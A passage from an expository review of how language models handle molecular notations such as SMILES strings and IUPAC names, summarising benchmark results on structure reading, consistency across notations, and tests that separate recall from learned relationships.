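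For example, `Oc1ccccc1C` represents 2-methylphenol, a disinfectant. If we number the atoms from left to right, the oxygen is 1, the ring carbons are 2 to 7, and the last carbon is 8, so the molecule has seven carbons. The digit `1` after atoms 2 and 7 shows that they are bonded to each other, closing the ring.

Now suppose the question asks for the shortest path from the oxygen (atom 1) to the last carbon (atom 8). Atoms 2 and 7 are neighbours in the ring, so the shortest path is 1–2–7–8, which is three bonds long. A model that measures distance along the string would wrongly count seven bonds.

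A harder test is to give the model a second string for the same molecule, such as `c1cccc(C)c1O`, and ask which atom in one string corresponds to which atom in the other. In the second string, the oxygen is atom 8 and the carbon outside the ring is atom 6. Working around the ring from these two shows that atoms 1 to 8 of the first string correspond, in order, to atoms 8, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the second. There are 40,320 ways to pair eight atoms with eight others, so a model is very unlikely to get the right answer by guessing.

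In *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2025) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five tasks of this general kind, with five solved examples in each prompt. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 250,000 examples that a program had generated.

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given group present? | 88% | 89% | 99% |
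| Count the rings of a given size | 60% | 63% | 87% |
| Length of the longest carbon chain | 29% | 30% | 99% |
| Join two fragments | 19% | 15% | 90% |
| Rewrite as canonical SMILES | 11% | 15% | 95% |

The two large models did well only on the first task, a yes-or-no question that a model can often answer by spotting a run of characters. Their failure at canonical SMILES is limited evidence that they misunderstand molecules, because the canonical string depends on one program's arbitrary rules. A model could understand the molecule perfectly and write a valid string for it but still be marked wrong. The trained Llama shows that a fairly small general-purpose model can learn all five tasks, so GPT-4o's low scores probably reflect too little practice with SMILES rather than an inherent limit of language models.

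### ChemIQ and the arrival of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The main training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the algorithm makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Users can often set how much the model writes before answering, which developers call the reasoning budget.

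Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested how much reasoning helps models answer questions about molecules. Their test, ChemIQ, has 816 questions in eight categories. None are multiple choice, and the models had no access to chemistry software. Three models without reasoning (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off) answered between 3% and 7% of the questions correctly. Three reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered between 50% and 57% correctly. The gap is much smaller on ChemBench, where GPT-4o scored 61% and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 64%.

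The table compares two OpenAI models on five of the categories. The guessing column gives Runcie and colleagues' estimate of what random answers would score.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | o3-mini, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the carbons | 4% | 4% | 92% |
| Shortest path between two atoms | 6% | 11% | 89% |
| Match the atoms of two strings | about 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Write the IUPAC name | 0% | 0% | 29% |
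| Write the product of a reaction | 0% | 18% | 56% |

GPT-4o did no better than chance at counting carbons, but its solubility predictions in Baker and colleagues' tests were useful, though not precise. So a model can predict a property reasonably well without being able to count a molecule's atoms exactly. On ChemIQ, an answer of 19 carbons is wrong if the molecule has 20, but that difference would hardly affect a solubility estimate.

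The 89% score on shortest paths is somewhat inflated. It is for canonical strings, which always began at one of the two marked atoms, so the other atom's position in the string gave a clue to the distance. Atom matching has no such clue when both strings are in random order, yet o3-mini still solved half of those questions, including one about a molecule with 24 atoms. A model probably has to recover the bonds in some form to do this.

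### Naming molecules

To write an IUPAC name, a model has to recognise the groups in a molecule and number their positions. For `Oc1ccccc1C`, it has to identify the ring with an oxygen-hydrogen group as a phenol, number that group's carbon 1, and place the extra carbon on carbon 2, which gives 2-methylphenol. Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that a standard program could convert back into the right molecule. On 100 drug-like molecules, GPT-4o produced no correct names, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35% to 44% right at its higher reasoning budgets.

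Public databases list names for many molecules, so some of these answers could have come from recall. Recall is unlikely for a second set, which the team generated by attaching six groups, chosen at random from a list of 40, to a benzene ring. Few chemists, if any, would have had a reason to make these combinations. At its medium and high settings, o3-mini named about 80% of them correctly.

A third set tested only the numbering. The team attached three halogen atoms to various ring systems, and o3-mini numbered at least 80% of the molecules correctly when the ring was benzene or pyridine. With naphthalene and quinoline, which each have two fused rings, it got only about 20% right. These molecules are not much larger, so size alone does not explain the drop. Fused rings are harder to follow in SMILES and have more complicated numbering rules, so the errors could come from misreading the structure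 or misapplying the rules.

Later models still often made mistakes when translating compound names. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the common names of compounds such as quinine. The models gave the right IUPAC name in 45% to 79% of cases and the right SMILES string in 29% to 57%. On simple questions about properties, the reasoning models scored around 90%.

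Hu and colleagues concluded that SMILES is the main obstacle. Their test only partly supports this, because a model given a common name must first recall the molecule's structure, and if it can't, it will fail in either notation. The gap between SMILES and IUPAC answers is better evidence of trouble with SMILES, although a model may also have memorised the IUPAC name as text that often appears beside the common name.

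### Properties that no one could have memorised

One category of ChemIQ questions uses invented properties. The researchers took a fixed ring framework with three open positions, each of which could hold fluorine, chlorine or bromine. They assigned a random whole number to each halogen at each position and defined a molecule's score as the sum of its three numbers. The prompt gave the strings and scores of seven molecules, and the model had to predict the score of an eighth.

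In a smaller version with two positions, suppose a molecule with fluorine at both scores 150. Changing only the first fluorine to chlorine gives 190, and changing only the second gives 170. The first change adds 40 and the second adds 20, so the molecule with chlorine at both positions should score 210. With three positions and three halogens, the scores depend on one starting value and two possible changes at each position. These are seven independent quantities, so seven well-chosen molecules are just enough to determine them.

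All the reasoning models answered between 95% and 100% of these questions correctly, even when the researchers added random noise to the scores. The models could not have recalled the numbers, which did not exist before the test. They had to identify which halogen was at which position, so the result is evidence that they can read some molecular structure, though the molecules were very simple. It doesn't show that they know any real structure-property relationship, because the numbers were random and knowing how chlorine differs from fluorine would not have helped. Runcie and colleagues describe the task as mainly mathematical.

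### Deducing a structure from spectra

The most demanding ChemIQ questions require working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data. An NMR instrument places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records signals from its hydrogen or carbon atoms. Each signal's position depends on the atoms nearby. For example, ethanol and dimethyl ether both have the formula C2H6O. Ethanol gives two carbon signals because only one of its carbons is next to the oxygen. Dimethyl ether gives one because its two carbons have identical surroundings.

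The team gave the models hydrogen and carbon signals for 46 molecules with up to ten atoms other than hydrogen. The reasoning models wrote the correct SMILES string for 73% to 94% of the molecules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. The models without reasoning got 20% to 30% right. The team had made the set harder by drawing half of the molecules from those that a specialised neural network had failed to rank first.

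The task was still easier than a chemist's usual work. The prompt included the molecular formula, which rules out most structures, and a program had simulated the spectra, so they contained no signals from impurities. Larger molecules were much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 of 50 drug-like molecules with up to 30 heavy atoms, even though it also received two-dimensional spectra that show which atoms are close to each other. One of the ten had 25 heavy atoms.

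A model might also reach the right structure by choosing the most familiar molecule with the given formula and making little use of the spectrum. In *MolP2SBench*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for this, again without tools. They hid part of a small molecule, offered two to four candidates for the missing piece, and supplied one kind of data, such as a spectrum. They then replaced the data with another candidate's and checked whether the model's choice changed to match. Guessing scores about 38%, and a model that ignored the data and always chose the same candidate could score at most 50%.

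GPT-6 Astra scored 93% with infrared spectra, which record the vibrations of bonds, so it was clearly using the data. It did less well with NMR, scoring 68% when given the most detailed carbon data. With the same data, Claude Opus 5 scored 69%, and two smaller open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, scored close to chance. These NMR questions are unusually hard because they include signals only for the visible part of the molecule and list them as calculated values rather than in the form chemists normally publish. The lower NMR scores suggest that the ChemIQ result depended on having a complete spectrum in a familiar format, but they do not contradict it.

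### Where structure reading breaks down

In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) argue that many ChemIQ tasks have become too easy to distinguish between current models. They wrote 5,111 questions that vary in the complexity of the molecule and the number of features to find in it. Depending on the question, the model must count a feature, list the atoms that form it, or write a molecule that has it. The best of the 38 open models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and no chemistry-specialised model exceeded 9%.

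Asking a model to list atoms helps show whether it guessed a correct count. A model might guess that a molecule has two rings because most molecules of that length do, but it cannot list the ring atoms without finding them. GPT-OSS-120B scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on listing. The small gap suggests that the strongest models have usually located the right atoms when they count correctly.

Accuracy fell as molecules became more complex, but it fell much further when a question had several parts. Much of this larger drop is expected because an answer counted only if every part was right. A model that gets 70% of single questions right would get all parts of a five-part question right only 17% of the time if the parts were independent. The top models did better than this calculation predicts, so asking for several features at once did not seem to make them worse at interpreting the molecule.

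Accuracy also depended on the kind of feature. The top models scored between 70% and 90% on questions about which atoms a molecule contains, but did poorly when asked to break it into the pieces a chemist might build it from. They handled aromatic rings and plain carbon chains well but had more trouble with molecules containing sulfur groups, nitriles or nitro groups.

Models were less accurate at writing a molecule with certain features when those features rarely occur together in PubChem. Bartmann and colleagues concluded that the models were not truly combining requirements. That is reasonable, because a model that relied on familiar examples would show the same drop. But rare combinations may also be harder to build, and the test does not separate the two explanations.

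Some mistakes came from patterns in the SMILES string. Two molecules can have the same bonds but be mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. SMILES marks the difference with `@` or `@@`, while chemists use the labels R and S. The symbol alone does not determine the label, because the symbol depends on the order in which the neighbouring atoms are written and the label depends on a ranking of those atoms. Some models skipped the ranking and inferred the label from the symbol.

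### Right answers with wrong steps

Runcie and colleagues found that a reasoning model's written steps often resemble a chemist's, but they caution that the steps may not describe how the model reached its answer. If the steps are wrong but the answer is right, the answer is weaker evidence that the model read the molecule's structure.

In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to check models' intermediate steps. Their test, ChemCoTBench-V2, has 5,620 questions. The model must fill in a fixed template, for example by stating the number of rings before giving its final answer, and a program checks the entries against chemical rules and, where possible, a reference solution. The team tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

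One task was to decide whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. On average, the models answered correctly 86.9% of the time, but all their steps matched the reference in only 29.9% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched all the reference steps most often, in 61% of cases, and got 94% of answers right.

A mismatch with the reference solution is not always an error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the reference solutions with the correct answers in front of them, and a model could reach the same answer by another valid route. But checks that use only chemical rules gave almost the same result, an average pass rate of about 30%, so most of the failures on this task were probably real errors. The standard is also strict, because one miscounted ring fails the whole sequence even if the final answer did not depend on it.

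DeepSeek-V3.2 got 64% of the same-molecule questions right when it answered directly. Filling in the template raised this to 86%, although only about 24% of its step sequences passed the checks. Writing about the structure seems to have helped the model even when some of what it wrote was wrong.

*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) also reports, for four open models, that correct answers do not always come with well-founded reasoning. Training one model to make fewer false statements about molecules did not lower its task performance, so those statements were probably not essential to its correct answers. These findings make a model's written reasoning poor evidence of how it reads a molecule. Scores on questions that are hard to answer by guessing, such as atom matching, are more reliable evidence.

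### Results from the newest models

MolecularIQ's published results cover only open models, so its top score of 47.5% does not show the best that models could do by late 2026. In a test by Su and colleagues, GPT-5.5 successfully rebuilt molecules from described changes, which suggests that it reads structures much better than GPT-4o does.

*Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 300 molecules, two-thirds of which contained a metal. Each model received a chemical drawing and had to give the 3D position of every atom. GPT-6 Astra built 85% of the molecules correctly, while GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the nine, managed 26%. The average success rate fell from 69% for molecules with up to 51 atoms to 43% for those with more than 107.

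The models worked from images rather than SMILES. They could write and run code, and chemistry software could handle much of the geometry, but they still had to interpret the drawing. For malayamycin A, a natural product, GPT-6.1 Sol overlooked two bold bonds that show which way two groups point. It generated the four possible arrangements instead and relied on a general principle of chemistry to choose between them, keeping the one with the lowest calculated energy, which was not the molecule in the drawing.

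General-purpose models have also contributed to molecules that work in the laboratory. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to five targets, although specialised models helped supply the sequences and select the candidates.

### What changed after GPT-3

The reasoning models differ from GPT-3 in at least four ways. Some of them are probably larger, and their training data, which the companies mostly do not disclose, probably include more chemistry. They have also been trained with reinforcement learning, and they write at length before answering. Any of these differences could have improved how well the models read molecular structures, and the tests in this section were not designed to measure their separate effects.

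Comparing reasoning settings within one model isolates the effect of longer reasoning in a model that has already learned to use it. GPT-OSS-120B scored 26.5% on MolecularIQ at its medium reasoning setting and 47.5% at its high setting, with the same weights. On the small-molecule NMR questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score ranged from 33% to 94% depending on its reasoning budget. These models needed enough reasoning to apply whatever they had learned about SMILES.

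DeepSeek-R1 did much better than DeepSeek-V3 on ChemIQ, although both started from the same pretrained network. Neither size nor pretraining data can therefore explain the difference, which must come from R1's later training, the longer reasoning it learned from that training, or both. The later training may have included chemistry problems. Pretraining may still have mattered, because R1 could hardly have reasoned about SMILES strings without having learned the notation somewhere.

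These results are also only limited evidence about how the fine-tuned GPT-3 models made their predictions. Those models gave a class or a number without any written working. GPT-4o could not reliably count carbons that way, and it is a far stronger model than ada, the small version of GPT-3 that both teams mainly used. So ada probably did not predict wavelengths and orbital energies by recovering each molecule's exact structure. Less precise information from the string, such as which groups it contained and roughly how many, may have been enough.

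## Writing the same molecule in different ways

If ada predicted orbital energies from rough features of a string, its predictions could change when someone writes the same molecule differently. The molecule's properties stay the same, so a model that identifies the molecule and then predicts from it should give one answer for every valid way of writing it. Ethanol, for example, boils at 78 °C whether a chemist writes `CCO`, `OCC` or the name. Bartmann and colleagues used this reasoning when they designed MolecularIQ. They argue that a model that does worse on non-canonical SMILES strings is probably relying on memorised canonical patterns. Rewriting a molecule also has an advantage over disguising its characters, because every symbol keeps its meaning.

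Consistency is the share of molecules for which a model gives the same answer in two notations. It differs from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model classifies ten compounds as soluble or insoluble. From SMILES strings it gets compounds 1 and 2 wrong, and from names it gets compounds 3 and 4 wrong. Its accuracy is 80% in both notations, but its two answers differ for four compounds, so its consistency is 60%. If it had got compounds 1 and 2 wrong both times, its consistency would have been 100% with the same accuracy.

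A program that always answers "soluble" is perfectly consistent without using any chemistry. Answers can also agree by chance. If a model answers "soluble" 70% of the time in each notation, and the answers in the two notations are unrelated, they will still match in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases.

### One notation, many spellings

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on canonical SMILES strings to sort molecules into three HOMO classes. They then generated ten other valid SMILES strings for each of 8,578 test molecules. The model gave the same class for all 11 strings for only 1,622 molecules, or 19%. For 344 molecules, none of the ten new strings got the same class as the canonical one.

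This is a strict standard, because one different answer in ten is enough to fail. If each new string had an independent 90% chance of matching the canonical answer, only 35% of molecules would pass. Many of the mismatches were also invalid answers rather than changes of class. The model had learned to answer 0, 1 or 2, but unfamiliar strings often led it to write some other character. It gave a valid class for all ten new strings of only 2,436 molecules. The 1,622 consistent molecules must be among these, so the model was fully consistent on about two-thirds of the molecules for which all ten answers were valid.

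The team then added five alternative strings for each training molecule and fine-tuned GPT-3 again. The new model was fully consistent for 7,243 molecules, or 84%, and gave only valid classes for 8,488. So further training could reduce the inconsistency. Xie and colleagues suggested that the more varied training had given the model "a more robust understanding of molecular structures".

The second model may have become better at reading structure, or it may have switched to a cruder pattern, such as counting atom symbols. Rearranging a SMILES string usually leaves these symbols unchanged, so a model that only counted them would give consistent answers while still confusing ethanol with dimethyl ether. Training on rearranged strings discourages rules that depend on the order of the symbols, but not rules that depend on how many there are. Agreement is also easier if most molecules fall into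 a single broad class.

The first model's failure is more informative because a model that only counted letters would have passed. The first model must have been sensitive to the order in which one program writes atoms, which has nothing to do with a molecule's orbital energies.

Training on alternative strings can help a network that hasn't been trained on general text. In *SMILES Enumeration as Data Augmentation for Neural Network Modeling of Molecules*, Bjerrum (2017) used these strings to make a dataset 130 times larger and trained a small neural network on it. R² on the test molecules rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Averaging the predictions for each molecule's different strings raised it to 0.68, presumably because some of the errors cancelled out.

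Newer models are still sensitive to how a molecule is written. Bartmann and colleagues changed the SMILES strings in their counting and atom-listing questions by starting at a different atom, replacing the lower-case letters of aromatic rings with explicit double bonds, or changing the ring numbers. Each change lowered accuracy for all ten of the best open models, including GPT-OSS-120B. Writing out the double bonds may make a question harder, because the model has to work out that the ring is aromatic. Changing the ring numbers adds no such step. For example, it turns benzene from `c1ccccc1` into `c8ccccc8`, with the same atoms in the same order.

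Models trained on chemistry have the same weakness. In *Chemical Language Models Have Problems with Chemistry*, Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues tested whether such models reconstruct a molecule's structure from its SMILES string. Their test, AMORE, compares a molecule's embedding with the embeddings of a rewritten version and of another molecule, according to AIRI, a research institute involved in the work. The two versions of the same molecule should be closer to each other than to the other molecule. The chemical language models scored well below models that work on molecular graphs, so training on molecules does not by itself make a model insensitive to how a molecule is written.

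Spelling can also affect published scores. *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation* (2025) examined 174 publications and could not establish how the SMILES strings had been prepared for 61 of them. Two papers may therefore test the same molecules in different spellings without readers knowing.

### SMILES strings against chemical names

A harder test is to switch between notations. In *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) paired each molecule's SMILES string with its IUPAC name. They tested models on predicting a reaction's product, predicting the ingredients from the product, and predicting molecular properties. When measuring how often a model's answers for the two notations agreed, they subtracted the agreement expected by chance.

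The general-purpose models, which included GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3 Opus, were tested only on predicting reaction products. Over 300 reactions, consistency beyond chance was between 0% and 1% for every model. Most models were more accurate with names than with SMILES strings, though LlaSMol, a chemical model trained on SMILES strings, was more accurate with SMILES. The reasoning models were more accurate than the others but not correspondingly more consistent.

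The figure is so low partly because two answers counted as a match only if they were identical. In one of the paper's examples, the right product is `COc1ccc2c(c1)C(O)c1ccccc1CC2`, and its name is about 70 characters long and contains more than a dozen numbers. One wrong digit in the name would prevent a match, and so would using another valid name for the compound. Each comparison also paired an answer in the same notation as its question with an answer in a different notation. To produce the second answer, the model has to translate as well as predict.

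The difficulty of a task also affects consistency. Two wrong answers to a reaction question will rarely match because there are countless wrong products, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. A model that usually predicts the wrong product will therefore have low consistency even if it reads both notations equally well. Asking the same question twice in the same notation would show how much the models' answers vary anyway, but Yan and colleagues report no such comparison. The 1% figure is good evidence that these models could not predict products reliably, but little evidence about whether their property predictions depend on notation.

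Their translation result needs similar caution. They found that o3-mini translated between SMILES strings and names correctly only 0.3% of the time, and took this as a sign that it had learned no connection between them. Yet o3-mini correctly named up to 29% of the drug-like molecules in ChemIQ, where answers did not have to match one exact name. The two tests also used different molecules and prompts, but the difference in scoring probably explains part of the gap.

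Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models, GPT-2, Mistral 7B and CodeT5, on paired strings and names. Agreement was much higher for property predictions. The table shows some of their results for predicting whether a compound enters the brain (BBBP), causes side effects (SIDER) or failed clinical trials because of toxicity (ClinTox).

| Task and model | Same answer in both notations | Expected by chance | Right with SMILES | Right with names |
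|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP, GPT-2 | 84% | 57% | 84% | 81% |
| SIDER, GPT-2 | 61% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| SIDER, Mistral | 98% | 55% | 65% | 66% |
| ClinTox, Mistral | 100% | 86% | 92% | 92% |

Mistral's near-perfect consistency is not strong evidence of learning, because its accuracy on both tasks is almost exactly what a program would score by always giving the more common answer. GPT-2's result on BBBP is better evidence, because its accuracy is well above what such a program would score.

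For solubility, the fine-tuned GPT-2's predictions from a compound's SMILES string and from its name typically differed by about 2.1 units on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of more than 100. This gap was larger than the model's typical error against the measurements, which was about 1.2 units with SMILES strings and 1.8 with names. If the model had identified the molecule from both notations, its predictions would not differ so much.

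### Training a model to agree with itself

Yan and colleagues then tried to correct the inconsistency directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*. Call these probabilities *P*(*y*) when the question contains a SMILES string and *Q*(*y*) when it contains the name. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)).

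It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The team calculated it in both directions and added the result to the quantity that training minimizes. There are far too many possible answers to sum over, so they estimated it from a sample.

The penalty made the models more consistent but left accuracy mostly unchanged. Of the 300 test reactions, 46 went from inconsistent to consistent and six went the other way. In the more complicated reactions, the model often replaced two different wrong products with the same wrong product. When it had been right in one notation and nearly right in the other, the penalty sometimes made both answers right. There were exceptions, such as Mistral's accuracy on BBBP with SMILES strings, which rose from 68% to 84%.

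Yan and colleagues' experiment shows that training can make a model more consistent without improving its chemistry, so high consistency after such training is weak evidence of understanding. But their conclusion that consistency and accuracy are independent is too strong as a general rule. A model that is always right must also be consistent, and both consistency and accuracy rose when the team increased GPT-2's training data from about 80,000 reactions to nearly a million.

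The team also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 with random weights on the same reactions and properties, which helps show what pretraining contributes. This copy was only slightly less accurate and consistent overall than the pretrained version. On BBBP, the random copy scored 82% with SMILES strings, against 84% for the pretrained one, and on SIDER it scored 64% against 56%. Yan and colleagues took the overall difference as a sign that the pretraining data contain useful chemistry, but general practice with text could explain it just as well. GPT-2 is also small, and most of these datasets have more than a thousand training examples, so pretraining had less to contribute than it might with a few dozen.

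### Which notations general models handle best

Baker and colleagues compared five notations by how accurately four general-purpose models completed five property-prediction tasks from MoleculeNet. The table shows the models' errors in predicting solubility when they were given no solved examples.

| Model | SMILES | SELFIES | InChI | IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
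| GPT-4o | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 | 1.77 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.31 | 2.42 |

Names gave the best results for three of the four models, and InChI gave better results than SMILES for all four. Over all five tasks, names and InChI were both significantly better than SMILES. A difference in accuracy means that at least some predictions changed, but these averages do not show how often a model changed its prediction for a given molecule.

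One likely reason the models do better with names is that names are more familiar. IUPAC names appear in ordinary sentences about compounds, and "IUPAC" was the most common notation label in the Dolma corpus. SELFIES strings are rare online, and the models did poorly with them until they were given examples. GPT-4o's error in predicting the energy of dissolving in water was 12.2 with SELFIES and no examples, but 1.57 with five examples, about the same as with SMILES. However, Baker and colleagues chose examples that resembled the molecule in question, so the model may have done well by predicting values close to those in the examples.

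If names help because they are familiar, some of the benefit may come from recall. Text about dichloromethane often gives its properties, so a model given the name could recall them. The BACE dataset offers a rough check, because half its molecules had no name in PubChem and the team generated names for them with a program. With no examples in the prompt, names helped Gemini considerably on BACE but made little difference or hurt performance for the other three models. The results for those three fit the recall explanation, although the models were close to guessing in most notations anyway.

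Familiarity cannot fully explain the results, because InChI is mentioned less often than SMILES in Dolma. InChI includes the molecular formula, and the models counted atoms almost perfectly from InChI strings, but with about 40% accuracy from names and lower accuracy from SMILES. However, success at counting a molecule's atoms was significantly related to property prediction on only one of the five tasks.

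*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* separates the effect of familiarity from that of content more cleanly by testing both canonical and randomly rearranged SMILES strings, which follow the same rules and carry the same information. Across 16 models, canonical SMILES was the best notation or tied for best 66 times, compared with 38 times for randomised SMILES, so a familiar ordering seems to help.

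CML, a format that lists every atom and bond, had the highest count, 81. It did best at telling apart molecules whose structures differ only slightly, where it was among the best notations for 14 of the 16 models. It could also help with counting. GPT-5.4-Mini counted the places where a molecule can form hydrogen bonds with 81% accuracy using SMILES and 98% using CML. Names were best for matching molecules to written descriptions for all 16 models. The best notation therefore depends on whether the task calls for exact structure or for facts that people usually write in words.

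### Notation and wording in newer models

*ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and varied the wording of the questions as well as the notation. The largest differences it highlights between notations were in three models. Kale-Chem, a chemical model, was 27 percentage points more accurate with names than with SMILES strings at deciding whether two representations describe the same molecule. An older Mistral model was 16 points more accurate with names at counting rings. Llama 2 was 13 points more accurate with SMILES at judging which molecules are similar.

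The wording of the question could matter even more. The team asked in four equivalent ways whether a compound had failed clinical trials because of toxicity. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy ranged from 24% to 90%, and Llama 3's from 9.5% to 90.5%. Llama 3's lowest and highest scores add up to 100%, as they would if it answered "toxic" for every molecule with one wording and "not toxic" for every molecule with another. In that case, its 90.5% would reflect no information about the molecules.

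A model this sensitive to wording would also give different answers when the notation changed, even if it could interpret both notations perfectly. A good consistency test therefore needs a baseline for how often answers change when the notation stays the same. ChemDIRT compares wordings but reports average accuracy, not whether the answers for each molecule agree.

It also limited answers to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that write out their reasoning. Reasoning models often need far more than that to work through a SMILES string, so the results may understate what they can do. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, so it leaves open how consistent the strongest models of late 2026 are when they can reason at length.

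### Chemists also prefer some notations

Human chemists also handle some notations better than others. Many can predict a compound's behaviour from a drawing but would struggle with a long InChI, which doesn't mean they know no chemistry. People and models can have opposite strengths. GPT-4o could count the carbons in phthalazin-1-ylhydrazine from the name but not from the SMILES string. Baker and colleagues point out that people find the string easier, because counting its `c`s takes little training, while working from the name takes expertise.

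A model can make a wrong prediction because it misread the notation or because it doesn't know how the molecule behaves. If it predicts solubility well from names but badly from SMILES strings, it may know a good deal of chemistry that it can use only when the input is familiar. The inconsistency is evidence against the model understanding molecules independently of notation, but not against it knowing some chemistry.

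The objection is weaker when only the spelling changes within one notation. A chemist who can read `CCO` can also read `OCC`, perhaps more slowly, and would not change a prediction because a ring was numbered differently. The fine-tuned GPT-3 did change answers, so it had not fully learned how SMILES works, whatever else it had learned from the examples.

To test a model's chemical knowledge separately from its ability to read the notation, researchers could first ask it to list each molecule's atoms and bonds, then compare its predictions only for molecules it had read correctly in both notations. Any remaining disagreement would be harder to attribute to misreading. Even if the predictions all agreed, researchers would still have to rule out memorised facts, because a model could identify both `OCC` and `C(O)C` as ethanol and recall that ethanol mixes with water.

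## Hiding information to separate recall from learned relationships

Researchers can hide information from a model to test whether it remembers a value or works it out from the molecule's structure. In this method, which they call blinding, they can leave out the name of the property, change the values so that they no longer match published figures, or disguise the molecule. If the model's score falls, it was probably using whatever they hid. But the same disguise can block a remembered value and also remove the chemistry the model would need to work the value out.

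### Molecular weight and the counting shortcut

Joe, Song and Chang (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, changed only the property values, transforming them mathematically across 56 tasks. They gave seven language models solved examples in the prompt and asked for the value of a new molecule. The models predicted untransformed molecular weight almost perfectly. When the transformation was nonlinear, they did worse, and conventional machine learning overtook them.

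Molecular weight is unusual because it is just a sum over atoms. Ethanol has two carbons, six hydrogens and an oxygen, so its weight is 2 × 12.011 + 6 × 1.008 + 15.999 = 46.07. A model needs only the atomic weights and a count of the atoms to calculate it. The length of the string also gives a fairly good rough estimate, because each extra `C` in a chain adds a carbon and two hydrogens, or about 14 units. Joe and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to shortcuts of this sort.

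The shortcut would still work if every weight were doubled, because each extra `C` would still add a fixed amount. Squaring the weights would break it, because an extra `C` would then add about 1,500 to ethanol's value but about 5,800 to the value of a molecule that weighs 200. A model that only adds up contributions would predict the wrong values, so it would have to learn the new relationship from the examples.

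But chemists also calculate molecular weight by counting atoms, so calling it a shortcut is a little harsh. And a model could count every atom correctly but fail to work out that someone had squared the answers, which would be a failure of mathematics. The result shows that an excellent score on one property can depend on a very simple rule. It is weaker evidence about properties that have no such rule.

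Joe and colleagues also tried to predict which tasks suit language models. The distribution of the values helped, as did an index of how sharply a property changes between similar molecules.

### Checking the later digits

In March 2026, Busch and colleagues applied the idea to real chemical properties and hid information in more ways. They tested a small, a medium and a large model from each of the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. The three datasets, all from MoleculeNet, cover solubility (ESOL), the lipophilicity of 4,200 compounds, and the calculated atomisation energies of 6,834 small molecules (QM7). Atomisation energy is the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms. The researchers gave the models 0, 60 or 1,000 solved examples.

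The runs without examples were designed to bring out memorised values. The solubility prompt named the dataset, told the model it was an expert chemist who knew that dataset very well, and asked for only the number. The team then checked the answers digit by digit.

Suppose the measured value is −3.47 and the model answers −3.12, which has the right first digit. If the model is only estimating, and its estimates are typically off by about one unit, the second digit is close to random. Of 1,000 answers with the right first digit, about 100 should also have the right second digit, and about ten of those should have the right third digit. If the model is reproducing published numbers, nearly all 1,000 should also have the right second and third digits. The test therefore measures the share of matching answers that still match at the next digit, which is a better sign of recall than the raw number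 of matches.

The team included the atomic weights and the Wikipedia boiling points to check that the test could detect recall. They included the antiviral measurements, which were released in 2025 after the models' training, to check that the test would not find recall where there should be none. The table combines results from the nine models, and the correlations are medians across them.

| Values | Correlation | First three digits right | Matches that survive the second digit | Matches that survive the third digit |
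|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility (ESOL) | 0.78 | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Atomisation energy (QM7) | 0.01 | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Antiviral potency, after training | 0.37 | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Atomic weights | 1.00 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points | 0.88 | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% |

Results on the three old benchmarks resemble those on the antiviral data, which the models cannot have seen, and differ sharply from those on the two memorised sets. The exception is the 17.8% for atomisation energies. Busch and colleagues traced it to the data. Some second digits are much more common than others, so a model guesses them correctly by luck more often. The excess disappears at the third digit, but it would have persisted if the model were recalling the values.

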